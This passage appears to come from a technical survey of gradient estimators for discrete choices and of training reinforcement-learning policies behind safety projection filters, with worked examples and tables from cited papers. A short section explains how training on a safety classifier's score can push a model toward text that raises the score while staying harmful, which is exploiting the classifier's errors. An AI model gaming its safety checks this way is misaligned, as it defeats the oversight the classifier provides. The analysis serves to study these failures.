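and training should lower p. The straight-through estimator uses the slope 2(z − 0.45), which is 1.1 at z = 1 and −0.9 at z = 0. Its average is 0.3 × 1.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.3, so training raises p instead.

At other values of p, the average is 2p − 0.9, which is zero at p = 0.45, so training stops there. The expected cost at that point is 0.2475, compared with 0.2025 at the true optimum, p = 0. The two points differ because 2p − 0.9 is the derivative of (p − 0.45)², the cost at the average value of z, rather than the derivative of the expected cost. The cost would be zero at z = 0.45, but the program only draws 0 or 1.

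Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, explain the bias for any number of options. As with any constant baseline, subtracting the average cost from every f(i) changes nothing. The true gradient is then

Σᵢ Σⱼ πⱼ [f(i) − f(j)] ∇πᵢ,

where j is the option drawn and i an alternative. The straight-through average is the same sum with f(i) − f(j) replaced by a first-order approximation, the slope at j times the step from j to i. In the example, the slope at 0 predicts that moving to 1 changes the cost by −0.9, and the slope at 1 predicts a change of +1.1. The real change is +0.1.

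The approximation is exact when f is linear. Franceschi, Niepert and colleagues (2019) show in *Learning Discrete Structures for Graph Neural Networks* that, for a squared cost of a yes/no choice, it is correct only at p = ½. They still used it to learn which links to include in a network of scientific papers, where links help classify each paper by topic. With three quarters of the known links missing, learning the links raised accuracy from 64% to 72% on one dataset and from 67% to 74% on another. These results show that a biased gradient can be useful, but not how well an unbiased one would have done.

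*Straight-Through Estimator as Projected Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2019) justifies the update differently, as moving each sampled value a little way down its slope and then fitting a discrete distribution to the moved values. In the example, this procedure also raises p from 0.3 and so raises the expected cost, which shows that the geometric interpretation doesn't remove the update's bias.

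### Averaging the slopes at both ends

In the example, the average of the two slopes is (1.1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.1, the exact derivative. Liu and colleagues' estimator, ReinMax, likewise replaces f(i) − f(j) with the average of the slopes at i and j, times the step between them. This is a second-order approximation, exact for quadratic functions. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) describes it as the trapezoidal rule. The difference f(i) − f(j) is the area under the slope between the two points. The straight-through estimator approximates that area by a rectangle as high as the slope at one end, and ReinMax by a trapezoid through the slopes at both ends.

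ReinMax still evaluates the slope only at the sampled choice. For a yes/no choice, it divides that slope by twice the probability of the value drawn, so the slopes at the two values each get a weight of one half on average. The table compares single-sample estimates of the derivative with respect to p, using the exact mean cost as the baseline for the score-function estimator.

| Estimator | If z = 1 | If z = 0 | Average | Standard deviation |
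|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 1.10 | −0.90 | −0.30 | 0.92 |
| ReinMax | 1.83 | −0.64 | 0.10 | 1.13 |
| Score-function | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The score-function estimator is by far the best for a single choice, but it gets noisier as choices are added. If the program makes 128 such choices and its loss is the sum of their losses, the estimator multiplies every choice's log-probability gradient by the total loss, most of which comes from the other 127 choices. Its standard deviation for each choice rises to 1.13, the same as for ReinMax, and reaches 3.2 with 1,000 choices. The other two estimators are unaffected because backpropagation gives each choice the slope of its own loss.

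Liu and colleagues tested almost exactly this problem, with 128 yes/no choices and costs of |z − 0.45| raised to the power 1.5, 2 or 3. In all three cases, ReinMax came close to the optimum faster than the other methods, and the straight-through estimator did poorly. ReinMax is exact only for the squared cost. At p = 0.3, its average has the correct sign but is about half the true derivative for the power 1.5 and about twice for the power 3. They also found that score-function methods did better than ReinMax on simpler problems with few choices or large batches.

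### Gumbel-softmax and its temperature

Another approach makes the choice itself continuous. The Gumbel-max method from the previous section adds random noise G to the logits and picks the largest result. Gumbel-softmax, also known as the Concrete distribution, replaces that hard pick with

S = softmax((θ + G)/τ).

Each component of G is −log(−log u), with u uniform between 0 and 1, and τ is the temperature. S is a relaxation, a mixture of options such as 90% of one and 10% of another. As τ approaches 0, S approaches a one-hot vector that picks each option with the correct probability. For any τ above 0, S is a smooth function of θ and the noise, so the pathwise gradient can be used.

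*Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (Paulus, Maddison and Krause, 2020) states that the relaxed gradient is unbiased for the relaxed objective E[f(S)] but biased for the original E[f(D)]. The relaxed gradient also requires f to accept mixtures of the discrete choices, which many programs can't do.

The straight-through variant avoids mixtures in the forward pass by giving f the hard choice D, the largest component of θ + G. It uses the derivative of S in the backward pass. According to Paulus and colleagues, straight-through estimators are not known to be unbiased for the gradient of any objective.

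For the yes/no example, we can calculate how both versions depend on temperature. The true derivative is 0.10.

| Temperature τ | Gumbel-softmax average | Standard deviation | Straight-through variant average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | 0.52 | −0.10 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.3 | 0.05 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 4.1 | 0.09 | 9 |

At high temperatures the estimates are stable but have the wrong sign. At low temperatures their average is nearly right, but their noise grows as 1/√τ because S changes only when the two noisy logits are almost equal, and then it changes steeply. Narrowing the smoothing width of a step has the same effect.

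As τ goes to 0, Gumbel-softmax approaches the true derivative for any smooth f. For a yes/no choice, the straight-through variant instead approaches the average of f's slopes at 0 and 1, as in ReinMax. Some bias therefore remains unless f is quadratic or that average happens to equal f(1) − f(0).

Many implementations of the plain straight-through estimator and ReinMax also have a temperature setting, but lowering it does not reduce the bias. Liu and colleagues found that these two estimators worked best at temperatures of 1 or more, while the Gumbel methods worked best at 1 or less, so it is a mistake to copy a temperature from one family to the other.

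The Gumbel-Rao estimator of Paulus and colleagues reduces the variance of the straight-through variant without changing its average or bias. Many noise values lead to the same hard choice, so after drawing D, the estimator averages the backward derivative over several noise values consistent with D. This needs no further evaluations of f. The lower variance makes lower temperatures usable.

### Removing the bias: REBAR and RELAX

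The relaxed reward can also serve as a baseline for the score-function estimator. As with Pervez's sample-dependent baseline, the program must add back whatever the baseline removes on average. REBAR (Tucker et al., 2017) does this with two relaxed samples. Let c(Y) = f(softmax(Y/τ)) be the relaxed reward for noisy logits Y = θ + G, and let Y′ be a second set of noisy logits, drawn to be consistent with the hard choice D.

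On average, c(Y) and c(Y′) are equal, so their averages have the same gradient. The gradient of the first is E[∇c(Y)]. The gradient of the second has two parts, because θ affects both the probability of D and the value of Y′ once D is fixed. Setting the two equal gives

E[c(Y′)∇log p(D)] = E[∇c(Y) − ∇c(Y′)].

The left side is what the baseline removes, and the right side is a pathwise expression that the program can compute. Wang and Bui write the full estimator as

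[f(D) − ηc(Y′)]∇log p(D) + η∇c(Y) − η∇c(Y′).

The estimator is unbiased for every weight η and every temperature, provided that c is smooth. Temperature now affects only the variance. With the exact correction and the best η, the variance would fall to 1 − ρ² of its original value, where ρ is the correlation between the score-function term and the term subtracted from it. A correlation of 0.9 would leave 19% of the variance. Estimating the correction adds some noise back.

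The smoothness condition matters for safety checks. Suppose f is a pass/fail verdict on a yes/no choice and the relaxed version passes whenever S exceeds ½. Then c(Y′) always equals f(D) and ∇c is zero almost everywhere, so REBAR with η = 1 returns zero for every sample.

RELAX, from Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), avoids this problem by replacing the relaxed reward with a separate, smooth neural network trained to reduce the variance. The real reward appears only as f(D), so it can be a black box with jumps. If the network is poorly trained, the estimator is noisy but still unbiased. RELAX is therefore one of the few methods in this section that can handle a pass/fail check without a substitute slope, though it requires training a second model.

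In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the biased estimator ReinMax outperformed the unbiased RELAX at training variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. The codes consisted of yes/no choices, and the score was the negative evidence lower bound on the training images, for which lower is better. With three evaluations of the loss per estimate, RELAX scored 101.99 on handwritten digits and ReinMax 97.83. On characters from many alphabets, RELAX scored 115.70 and ReinMax 107.51. The loss was smooth, which suits ReinMax, and the RELAX figures came from an earlier paper whose set-up Liu and colleagues followed closely.

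### Which bias is worth accepting

ReinMax has high variance. When Wang and Bui trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits, the standard deviation of the gradient estimates over 1,024 draws was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the straight-through estimator. They traced the difference to a term in ReinMax that depends on the sampled choice twice, and proposed two modifications. ReinMax-Rao replaces this term with a Gumbel-Rao estimate, which lowers the variance but adds some bias. ReinMax-CV keeps the term and uses Gumbel estimates to correct it. In theory this leaves ReinMax's bias unchanged, but the usual Gumbel-Rao code ignores part of a derivative, which adds a little bias.

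Each model trained for 160 passes over the data. The table gives the negative evidence lower bound on test images for four of the six code formats.

| Estimator | 4 choices of 8 options | 12 choices of 16 | 8 choices of 64 | 30 choices of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 137.01 | 114.46 | 115.45 | 136.45 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 128.72 | 102.71 | 106.03 | 101.74 |
| ReinMax | 127.27 | 100.86 | 103.35 | 100.80 |
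| ReinMax-Rao | 126.60 | 100.32 | 102.76 | 101.01 |
| ReinMax-CV | 126.63 | 100.57 | 102.96 | 100.49 |

At least one of the new estimators beat ReinMax in five of the six formats, but never by more than 0.7. Switching from the straight-through estimator to ReinMax improved the result by between 10 and 36, so on this task removing the first-order bias mattered far more than reducing the variance afterwards. ReinMax-Rao, the least noisy of the three ReinMax versions, was best for the two formats with the most options per choice. Both new methods take roughly three times as long per estimate as the others because they draw many noise samples.

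Better approximations are hard to find. Wang and Bui tried unequal weights for the two slopes, but equal weights worked best. Simpson's rule would also use the slope halfway between two options, which requires evaluating f on a mixture that no real choice produces. Other rules need second derivatives, which take too much computation for large networks.

The ranking also depends on f. In *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models*, Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026) replaced the Gumbel noise with a few steps of a diffusion process that gradually turns random noise into a choice. They used the resulting estimator, REDGE, to steer a model that filled in Sudoku grids. The model solved 1% of the puzzles alone and 89% when steered with REDGE. The strongest existing estimators reached the mid-80s, and the straight-through estimator did much worse. The researchers also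 steered an image generator towards text prompts, using a neural network to score how well each image matched. On this task, the straight-through estimator was about as good as REDGE, and ReinMax was far behind.

A plausible reason is the shape of the two rewards. The Sudoku score sums squared errors in the digit counts, so it is quadratic and ReinMax has no bias on it. The image score passes through two large networks, and averaging the slopes at two distant points need not be more accurate than using one. In that case, ReinMax adds variance without improving accuracy.

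### A step in the reward needs its own slope

All of these estimators except RELAX depend on the slope of f, and a pass/fail check has a slope of zero at every discrete output. Straight-through sampling passes the gradient back through the choice of output, but the gradient from the check is zero.

The three-output policy from the second section has rewards of 1, 0 and −1. If d₁ and d₃ are the first and third components of the one-hot vector, the formulas d₁ − d₃ and d₁ − 1[d₃ > ½] both give the correct reward for every output. With the first formula, the straight-through estimate is (0.33, 0.03, −0.36) for every sample, which is exact because the formula is linear. With the second, it is (0.21, −0.09, −0.12), which is the gradient without the penalty on the third output.

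Gourevitch and colleagues make the general point that the true gradient depends only on the values of f at the discrete outputs, while these estimators also depend on how f continues between them, and many continuations fit the same values. The linear formula is the right one here, but writing it requires knowing in advance which outputs fail, and nobody can list the failing replies of a language model.

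A smooth function can cause the same failure. The curve 3z² − 2z³ rises from 0 at z = 0 to 1 at z = 1 but is flat at both ends, so the straight-through estimator and ReinMax both return 0, while the true derivative with respect to p is 1. A safety classifier that scores unsafe outputs near 0 and safe ones near 1 can have a similar shape.

The penalty's step therefore needs a substitute slope for the backward pass, while the forward pass keeps the hard penalty. In the running example, z = θ + ε is already smooth, so nothing else needs a substitute. The simplest choice is a slope of 1 everywhere, as in the original straight-through rule for hard thresholds. Every sample then contributes 1 − 10 = −9 to the gradient, so θ decreases without bound.

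A common refinement applies the slope only near the threshold. With a slope of 1 for z between 0 and 2, and 0 elsewhere, the average gradient is

1 − 10 · P(0 < z < 2).

At θ = 0 the probability is 0.477 and the gradient is −3.77.

| Slope used for the step | Gradient at θ = 0 | Policy settles at θ | Violation rate there |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient, for comparison | −1.42 | −0.66 | 4.8% |
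| 1 everywhere | −9 | never | |
| 1 within distance 1 of the limit | −3.77 | −1.28 | 1.1% |
| ½ within distance 1 of the limit | −1.39 | −0.83 | 3.4% |

The area under the substitute slope explains these results. A real step rises by 1. A slope of 1 over a distance of 2 rises by 2, so it acts like a penalty of 20 spread over a ramp. Halving the slope makes the area 1, and the estimate becomes the exact gradient of a penalty that rises linearly from 0 at z = 0 to 10 at z = 2. This is the smoothing described in the previous section, with the same trade-off in choosing the width. A slope of 1 everywhere has infinite area and acts like a penalty of 10z with no upper limit.

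The second rule gives the gradient for a larger penalty, so seeing fewer violations with it doesn't show that its gradient is better. Raising λ would have had a similar effect without hiding the change in the code.

When the only hard step comes at the end of the calculation, a substitute slope is always the slope of some smoothed reward. This can fail when one hard step feeds into another, because the later slopes then depend on hard values that a smoothed program would never have produced. The updates may then not follow the gradient of any objective.

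### Backpropagating a classifier's score through text

A reward model or safety classifier usually computes a continuous score before any cut-off, so it has a useful slope, and only the sampling of tokens blocks the gradient. Nel (2026), in *GRADE*, trained a language model by backpropagating such a score through its generated tokens. The preferred version, GRADE-STE, uses the straight-through variant of Gumbel-softmax:

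1. Add Gumbel noise to the logits for the next token, keeping only the 256 most likely tokens to save memory.
2. Pass the most likely token after the noise to the model as the next input, with the softmax as its backward derivative.
3. Repeat until the reply is complete, then give the same tokens to the reward model.
4. Backpropagate the score through the reward model and all the generation steps.

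The gradient at each position estimates how the score would change if any other token replaced the sampled one, whereas the score-function estimator uses only one number per reply. But the estimate is a linear extrapolation from one token's embedding to another's, such as from "dull" to "moving", and the reward model may be far from linear between them.

The experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward model scored sentiment and classified more than 90% of held-out reviews correctly. Each method ran for 250 steps, each using 16 replies of up to 64 tokens.

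| Method | Test reward | Standard deviation of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE-STE | 0.763 | 0.003 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 |
| Gumbel-softmax without straight-through | 0.590 | 68.4 |
| PPO | 0.510 | not reported |

GRADE-STE clearly raised the reward most, but it may not have done best on the stated objective, which is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model. The KL divergence was about 10 to 12 for GRADE-STE and near zero for REINFORCE. If the KL values that Nel plots are the ones in the loss, the penalty for GRADE-STE was 1.0 to 1.2, several times its advantage in reward, so REINFORCE would have done better on the full objective.

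A KL divergence near zero also suggests that REINFORCE had barely changed the model, so its score may be close to the starting model's. All methods used the same learning rate, and a higher one might have suited REINFORCE better. Its run took about one hour, compared with two for GRADE-STE. Nel's significance tests compare rewards from the last fifth of training, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between random seeds.

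The low variance also calls for caution, because a small gradient has a small standard deviation even if it is mostly noise. It would be more informative to report each standard deviation relative to the size of its gradient. The Gumbel-softmax gradient can also have higher variance than REINFORCE, as the calculations for the yes/no example and the 68.4 in the table show, contrary to Nel's claim that it never does under mild conditions. The temperature was meant to fall from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but training stopped after 250, when it was still about 1.8. The experiment therefore tested only high temperatures, where noise is low and bias tends to be large.

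The method also restricts the choice of reward. The reward model must use the same vocabulary as the language model, since its inputs are vectors with one entry per vocabulary token. It must also be differentiable, which excludes unit tests, searches for forbidden strings, human ratings and classifiers available only through an outside service. Nel recommends PPO in such cases. One sentiment task with short replies gives little indication of how the method would behave on long answers, where the gradient passes through hundreds of generation steps.

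### The score and the verdict

Training on a classifier's score instead of its pass/fail decision also changes the objective. Suppose a safety classifier scores replies from 0 to 1 and passes everything above 0.5. One policy gives only replies that score 0.6. Another gives replies that score 0.95 in 70% of cases and 0.05 in the rest. The first policy averages 0.60 and always passes, while the second averages 0.68 and fails 30% of the time. Training on the score favors the second policy, whichever gradient estimator is used.

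Smoothing the verdict around the cut-off, for example with Φ((score − 0.5)/h), brings the objective closer to the pass rate. With h = 0.05, the objective is 0.98 for the first policy and 0.70 for the second. But the smoothed verdict is almost flat at a score of 0.05, so the gradient does little to correct the worst failures.

Another problem is that the classifier's gradient reflects its errors. It can point towards token changes that raise the score but leave the reply just as harmful. Attackers use the same kind of gradient to find text that fools a classifier. The score-function estimator can exploit an error only after the policy samples a reply that triggers it, whereas backpropagation can point towards the error from nearby text. Both methods maximise the same score, so both may end up exploiting the error, but backpropagation could do so sooner.

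Nel's test can't detect this because it measures success on new prompts by the reward model's score. The large KL divergence could reflect much more positive reviews or unnatural text that the reward model scores highly. Distinguishing between these would require human readers or a second classifier that wasn't used in training.

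## Training through a filter that corrects unsafe actions

A filter for text can reject or replace a bad reply, but it can't nudge the reply until it is acceptable. Continuous actions do allow small adjustments. If a controller requests slightly too much speed, a filter can lower the speed to the limit and leave the steering alone. A projection filter treats every unsafe action this way. It replaces the proposed action u with the nearest safe one:

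F(u) = the safe action v that minimises ‖v − u‖².

A safe proposal is its own nearest safe action, so it passes through unchanged.

The safe set depends on the current state and contains only actions after which the system can still avoid failure indefinitely. A car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall hasn't crashed yet, but braking can no longer stop it in time. Engineers usually derive the safe set from a model of the system's motion, often as a convex region inside the true safe set. Convexity guarantees a single nearest safe action.

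### Environment or last layer

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, by Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), compares two ways to train with such a filter. In the first, the filter is part of the environment. The policy proposes u, the environment executes F(u), and the learning algorithm needs no changes. In the second, the filter is the policy's last layer, so the policy outputs F(u) and backpropagation passes through the projection. Software can compute the derivative of F automatically by differentiating the equations that the nearest safe action satisfies.

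Both designs run the same steps, from state to proposed action to corrected action to reward, and differ only in which steps count as the policy. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is therefore the same in both. The training updates and the policies that training finds can still differ.

### The missing direction

Suppose an action has two components, the safe set is u₁ ≤ 1, and a deterministic policy proposes (3, 0.5). The filter corrects this to (1, 0.5). Suppose also that the reward is −u₁² − (u₂ − 1)², which is highest at (0, 1), well inside the safe set. The reward's gradient at the corrected action is (−2, 1), so training should lower u₁ and raise u₂.

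Near this proposal, a small change in u₁ has no effect on the corrected action, while a small change in u₂ changes its second component by the same amount. The filter's derivative matrix is therefore diag(0, 1). Backpropagation multiplies the reward gradient by this matrix, so (−2, 1) becomes (0, 1). Training raises u₂ to 1 and leaves u₁ at 3. The system then carries out (1, 1), which earns −1, although (0, 1) would earn 0.

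The estimate (0, 1) is unbiased because it is the exact gradient of the filtered reward. Its first component is zero because proposing 2.9 instead of 3 leads to the same action. The corrected action changes continuously with the proposal, so no boundary term is missing. The objective is flat in that direction, and more samples would not change this. Markgraf and colleagues call the cause action aliasing, meaning that many unsafe proposals share one safe replacement and so earn the same reward.

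For any flat boundary with unit normal n, the derivative matrix is I − nnᵀ, which removes only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary. Corners can remove all of it. With a second limit of u₂ ≤ 0, for example, the filter changes the proposal (3, 0.5) to (1, 0), and the derivative matrix is all zeros, so the whole gradient is lost.

The flat region remains when the filter is moved into the environment. A deterministic policy usually learns from a critic, a second network that estimates the total future reward of a proposal, and shifts its proposals in the direction that increases this estimate. An accurate critic gives the same value to all proposals that the filter replaces with the same safe action, so its slope here is again (0, 1).

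However, a learned critic is never perfectly accurate, and Markgraf and colleagues point out that its errors may help. A smooth network tends to round off the kink at u₁ = 1, which can leave some inward slope just beyond the limit. Further out, the errors could tilt the critic either way. In the last-layer design, the zero is part of the filter's derivative, so critic errors can't remove it.

### Penalties on the correction

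The usual remedy is to add a penalty for the size of the correction. With a penalty of 0.5‖u − F(u)‖², the proposal (3, 0.5) incurs a penalty of 0.5 × 2² = 2. The penalty's gradient is u − F(u) = (2, 0), and subtracting it makes the total gradient (−2, 1), which restores the lost direction. The total also matches the original gradient in size, but only by coincidence, since a proposal with u₁ = 5 would have given −4 in the first component.

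The penalty's gradient has to reach the proposal without passing through the filter. When the filter is part of the environment, subtracting the penalty from the reward is enough, because the critic evaluates proposals. In the last-layer design, the critic evaluates corrected actions, so if the penalty were subtracted from the reward, the matrix diag(0, 1) would still remove the inward component of its gradient. Developers therefore add the squared distance directly to the policy's loss.

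The gradient of a squared-distance penalty shrinks as the proposal nears the limit. With steps of 0.1 times the gradient, the excess over the limit shrinks by 10% a step and never reaches zero. The proposal approaches (1, 1), where the reward is still −1. A penalty equal to the distance would keep a slope of 1 up to the limit and could move the proposal across it, after which the proposal would follow the reward's own gradient. A fixed penalty for each correction has no slope beyond the limit and reintroduces the jump of a hard penalty. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which penalties that grew with the size of the correction often worked better than constant ones.

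They also propose a penalty critic for the last-layer design. This separate network estimates the discounted sum of present and future penalties that follow from a proposal, and the policy is trained by gradient descent directly on that estimate. Unlike the squared distance, the estimate can penalize an action that is safe now but leads to corrections later. In their illustrations, the penalty critic moved the proposal into the interior of the safe set, while the distance loss moved it only to the boundary. In a one-step problem, an exact penalty critic would equal the squared distance and also stop at the boundary, so the advantage must come from later steps or from the network's approximation errors.

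### Policies with noise

Adding noise to the policy's actions removes the completely flat region. If the policy adds normal noise with standard deviation 1 to each component of (3, 0.5), about 2.3% of proposals have u₁ below 1, and these earn different rewards. The gradient for the mean of u₁ is then −0.03, which is weak but has the correct sign, and it strengthens to −0.20 once the mean has fallen to 1. With the penalty, the gradient at a mean of 3 is −2.04.

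The score-function estimator needs a log-probability, but the corrected action doesn't have a usable one. In the example, 97.7% of corrected actions have u₁ equal to exactly 1, so the distribution has a spike there instead of a density. The rule from the second section also solves this problem, by using the log-probability of the proposed action with the reward of the corrected one. Markgraf and colleagues credit Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) with proving that this gives an unbiased gradient for projection filters.

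For one family of algorithms, the choice between the two designs makes no difference. Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) trains a noisy policy and computes advantages from the rewards received and a critic that estimates the value of states rather than actions. The states, rewards and log-probabilities are the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two designs therefore produce identical updates when they start from the same parameters, so differentiating through the projection has no benefit in this case.

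Their analysis doesn't cover PPO, but the same approach works there. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train robot policies behind a learned filter. They compute PPO's probability ratios from the proposed actions and take rewards from the filtered ones.

### The two designs in experiments

Deterministic policies are where the designs can diverge, and Markgraf and colleagues tested them on four simulated tasks:

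- **Pendulum:** balance a pendulum upright.
- **Quadrotor:** stabilise a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane.
- **Navigation:** steer a point robot to a goal past three obstacles, at least one of which lies between start and goal.
- **Energy:** run a building's battery and heat pump to hold the temperature steady at low cost.

In the first two tasks, the target state is well inside the safe region, so safety and reward rarely conflict. In navigation, the best safe actions tend to lie on the boundary.

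The deterministic algorithm was TD3, which trains a policy using the gradient of an action-value critic. Each setting had seven training runs, each evaluated with ten random seeds. The table gives the mean return, and values closer to zero are better. For the modified versions, it shows the best result among four penalty weights from 0.1 to 2. The last column gives the computing time of the plain last-layer design relative to that of the plain environment design.

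| Task | Environment | Environment, penalty | Last layer | Last layer, distance loss | Last layer, penalty critic | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 | 6.0 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 | 12.0 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 | 3.6 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 | 12.3 |

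Plain differentiation through the filter did clearly worse on every task except the pendulum, and several of its runs failed to converge. The plain environment design had no such failures. This fits the theory, because errors in the critic can provide a slope that the filter's derivative matrix removes.

Both remedies improved the last-layer design on all four tasks. The penalty critic was better on three, and the distance loss was better on navigation, where stopping at the boundary loses little reward. On each task, at least one remedy matched or beat the environment design with a penalty in a significance test. The comparison with the plain versions is less fair, because they had no weight to tune, while the table reports each remedy at its best weight, chosen after seeing the results. Returns varied widely, with standard deviations of around 20 on navigation.

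The improvement takes a lot of computation. Variants of the last-layer design took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long as the environment design. The ratio was smallest for navigation, where the filter only has to check that an action lies in a given set. In the other tasks, the filter has to check that every state the system might reach next lies in the safe region, which makes the projection a larger problem to solve and differentiate.

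With A2C, the two plain designs gave identical results, which is consistent with the proof. On the pendulum, adding a penalty for corrections to the reward raised the mean return from −177 to −25 at a weight of 0.5, but only to −156 at a weight of 2. Applying the distance loss to the policy's mean gave a mean return between −7 and −8 at every weight. On navigation, all the modifications lowered the return. Penalising corrections doesn't reliably make them rarer, since on this task the filter corrected about 100 actions per episode at penalty weights of 1 and 2, up from 57 without a penalty.

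### How a policy comes to depend on its filter

A policy trained behind a filter can learn to rely on it. In the two-component example with noise, the best mean for u₁ is 0 without a filter and 0.52 with one, because the filter cuts off the noise above 1 and so aiming high loses less reward. If the filter were then removed, 32% of actions would exceed the limit, compared with 16% for a mean of 0. The penalty of 0.5 times the squared correction lowers the best mean to 0.32 and the share of actions that would exceed the limit without the filter to 25%. Raising the penalty weight to about 2.9 would bring the best mean back to 0.

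Reducing this dependence can lower or raise performance. In Markgraf and colleagues' environment design with TD3, a penalty weight of 1 in the energy task cut corrections from 17 per episode to none, but the mean return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. On the quadrotor, a weight of 2 cut corrections from 194 to 46 and improved the return.

Whether a policy's dependence on the filter is a problem depends on whether the filter stays in place after training. Oh and colleagues argue for keeping it permanently. Under their theorem from the second section, a permanent filter doesn't reduce final performance, provided that it intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the set of states from which failure is avoidable. The theorem also assumes that every training episode starts inside that set, that rewards are bounded, and that the rewards, the dynamics and the filter don't change over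 time.

In each state, the filter maps every proposal to a safe action, and the policy can obtain any safe action by proposing it. The best value over all proposals therefore equals the best value over all safe actions, so the filtered problem and the problem restricted to safe actions have the same optimal values. A policy within ε of the optimum in the filtered problem is thus within ε of the best safe policy when its proposals pass through the filter.

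This is consistent with the vanishing gradient. In the worked case, the optimal proposal (0, 1) is available, as the theorem requires, but gradient training starting from (3, 0.5) doesn't find it. The theorem also carries over convergence guarantees, but only for algorithms that already have them for ordinary problems, such as Q-learning with a table of values.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car that either drove to a goal among pillars or circled quickly inside a wall. Their filters switched to a learned fallback action instead of projecting, which the theorem also allows. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could then come safely to a near stop. Over five random seeds per task, training with this filter had no violations. Another filter, which needed less computation and relied on a network's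 estimate of safety, allowed some violations, though fewer than two methods without a filter. Final returns matched or exceeded those of both unfiltered methods. The filter was always on during the tests, so the results don't measure how safe the policies would be alone.

The assumption about the filter is the hardest to meet. A filter that enforces a convex region inside the true safe set blocks some harmless actions. If the filter in the worked case enforced u₁ ≤ −1 when the true limit was 1, the best possible reward would be −1 instead of 0, and the theorem would not apply.

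A learned filter can start out much too strict. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) learn a flat boundary for each state and project actions onto its safe side, as in the worked case. Their filter avoids failures and any region where a learned model of the dynamics is uncertain. As the system collects data, the uncertain region shrinks and the filter permits more. They retrain the filter and the policy from scratch in each round. On a cart-pole and a simulated walker, they report at least 100 times fewer failures during training than established safe methods. The theorem would apply at best to the end of this process, once the filter had stopped changing and blocked only the actions that must be blocked.

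Zhang and colleagues use the same theorem to motivate *FAITH* but state that it gives no guarantee for their deployed controller, because their filter is an approximation. They also note that projection fails when there is no safe action to project onto, as may happen after a robot is pushed hard. Their filter is a network trained to make small corrections, with a heavy penalty for predicted harm above a threshold. If every action is harmful, it moves towards the least harmful one. On a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, they report a 99.95% safety rate in a walking task and 97% of the return achieved without a filter.

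### Training a policy to run alone

Cao and Borrelli instead require the network to be safe without its filter. They object that filtering does not guarantee the safety of the unfiltered policy, as the second section mentioned, and that frequent large corrections can pull a system far from its intended path. Their method trains a network to imitate an expert controller. After each imitation step, several safety steps move the network's own actions towards their projections, which the filter supplies as training targets. The filter is not used when the network runs.

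The theory assumes a fixed set of training states, convex safe sets and exact projections. It also assumes that each parameter update moves the network's actions roughly in the intended direction. If the program recomputes the projections at every safety step and the number of safety steps keeps growing, the actions approach the safe set. With a stricter limit on the errors in the updates, the distance between the actions and the best safe imitation stays bounded. Both results apply only to the training states.

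A simpler alternative is to add a squared-distance penalty to the imitation loss, but without a filter this leaves the action past the limit. Suppose the limit is u₁ = 1 and the task pulls u₁ outward with a constant slope of 2. A penalty of (λ/2)(u₁ − 1)² balances that pull at u₁ = 1 + 2/λ, which is 1.2 for λ = 10 and stays above 1 for any finite λ. With the filter, the same penalty would bring u₁ to 1, because the projection also removes the outward pull.

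Cao and Borrelli compared the approaches on a simulated racing car. They ran the learned policies without a filter, from 120 starting points for each of three to six training seeds.

| Controller | Episodes with a violation | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 26% | 5.171 |
| Expert with filter | 0% | 5.219 |
| Plain imitation | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Imitation of the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 |
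| Penalty in the loss, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Alternating safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 |

Copying only safe demonstrations still led to violations in 6.7% of episodes, because small errors can carry the car out of bounds. The alternating method had far fewer violations, and its laps were no slower. The gap in the penalty formula doesn't fully explain the difference. A larger penalty weight should narrow that gap, but raising the weight from 0.1 to 10 increased violations from 5.8% to 20.7%.

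The theory doesn't explain the racing result either, as Cao and Borrelli acknowledge. Only 6% to 7.5% of the states used in the safety steps needed a correction, and because all states share the network's parameters, about nine tenths of the resulting change fell on states that needed no correction. The benefit came through the training data: the learner drives during training and the expert labels the states it visits, so a safer learner collects different examples. New networks trained by plain imitation had a violation in 3.6% of episodes when their data came from an alternating run, and in 31% when it came from a plain imitation run.

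Violations in 1% of episodes are still far from the guaranteed safety of a valid filter, and Cao and Borrelli themselves describe a runtime filter as a sensible fallback.

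## Testing an estimator for bias

The earlier sections could give the exact bias of each estimator because their examples had one parameter or three outputs. A real training program combines a reward, a filter, a baseline, clipping and a KL term. Any of these can bias the gradient, and so can an ordinary programming mistake, so developers have to measure the bias. They can do so with four tests, which run from cheap and exact to expensive and realistic:

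1. Compare the estimator with the exact gradient on a problem small enough to enumerate.
2. Compare it with finite differences that reuse the same random numbers.
3. On the real model, compare its average with a large-batch score-function gradient.
4. Train with both estimators to convergence and compare violation rates and task reward.

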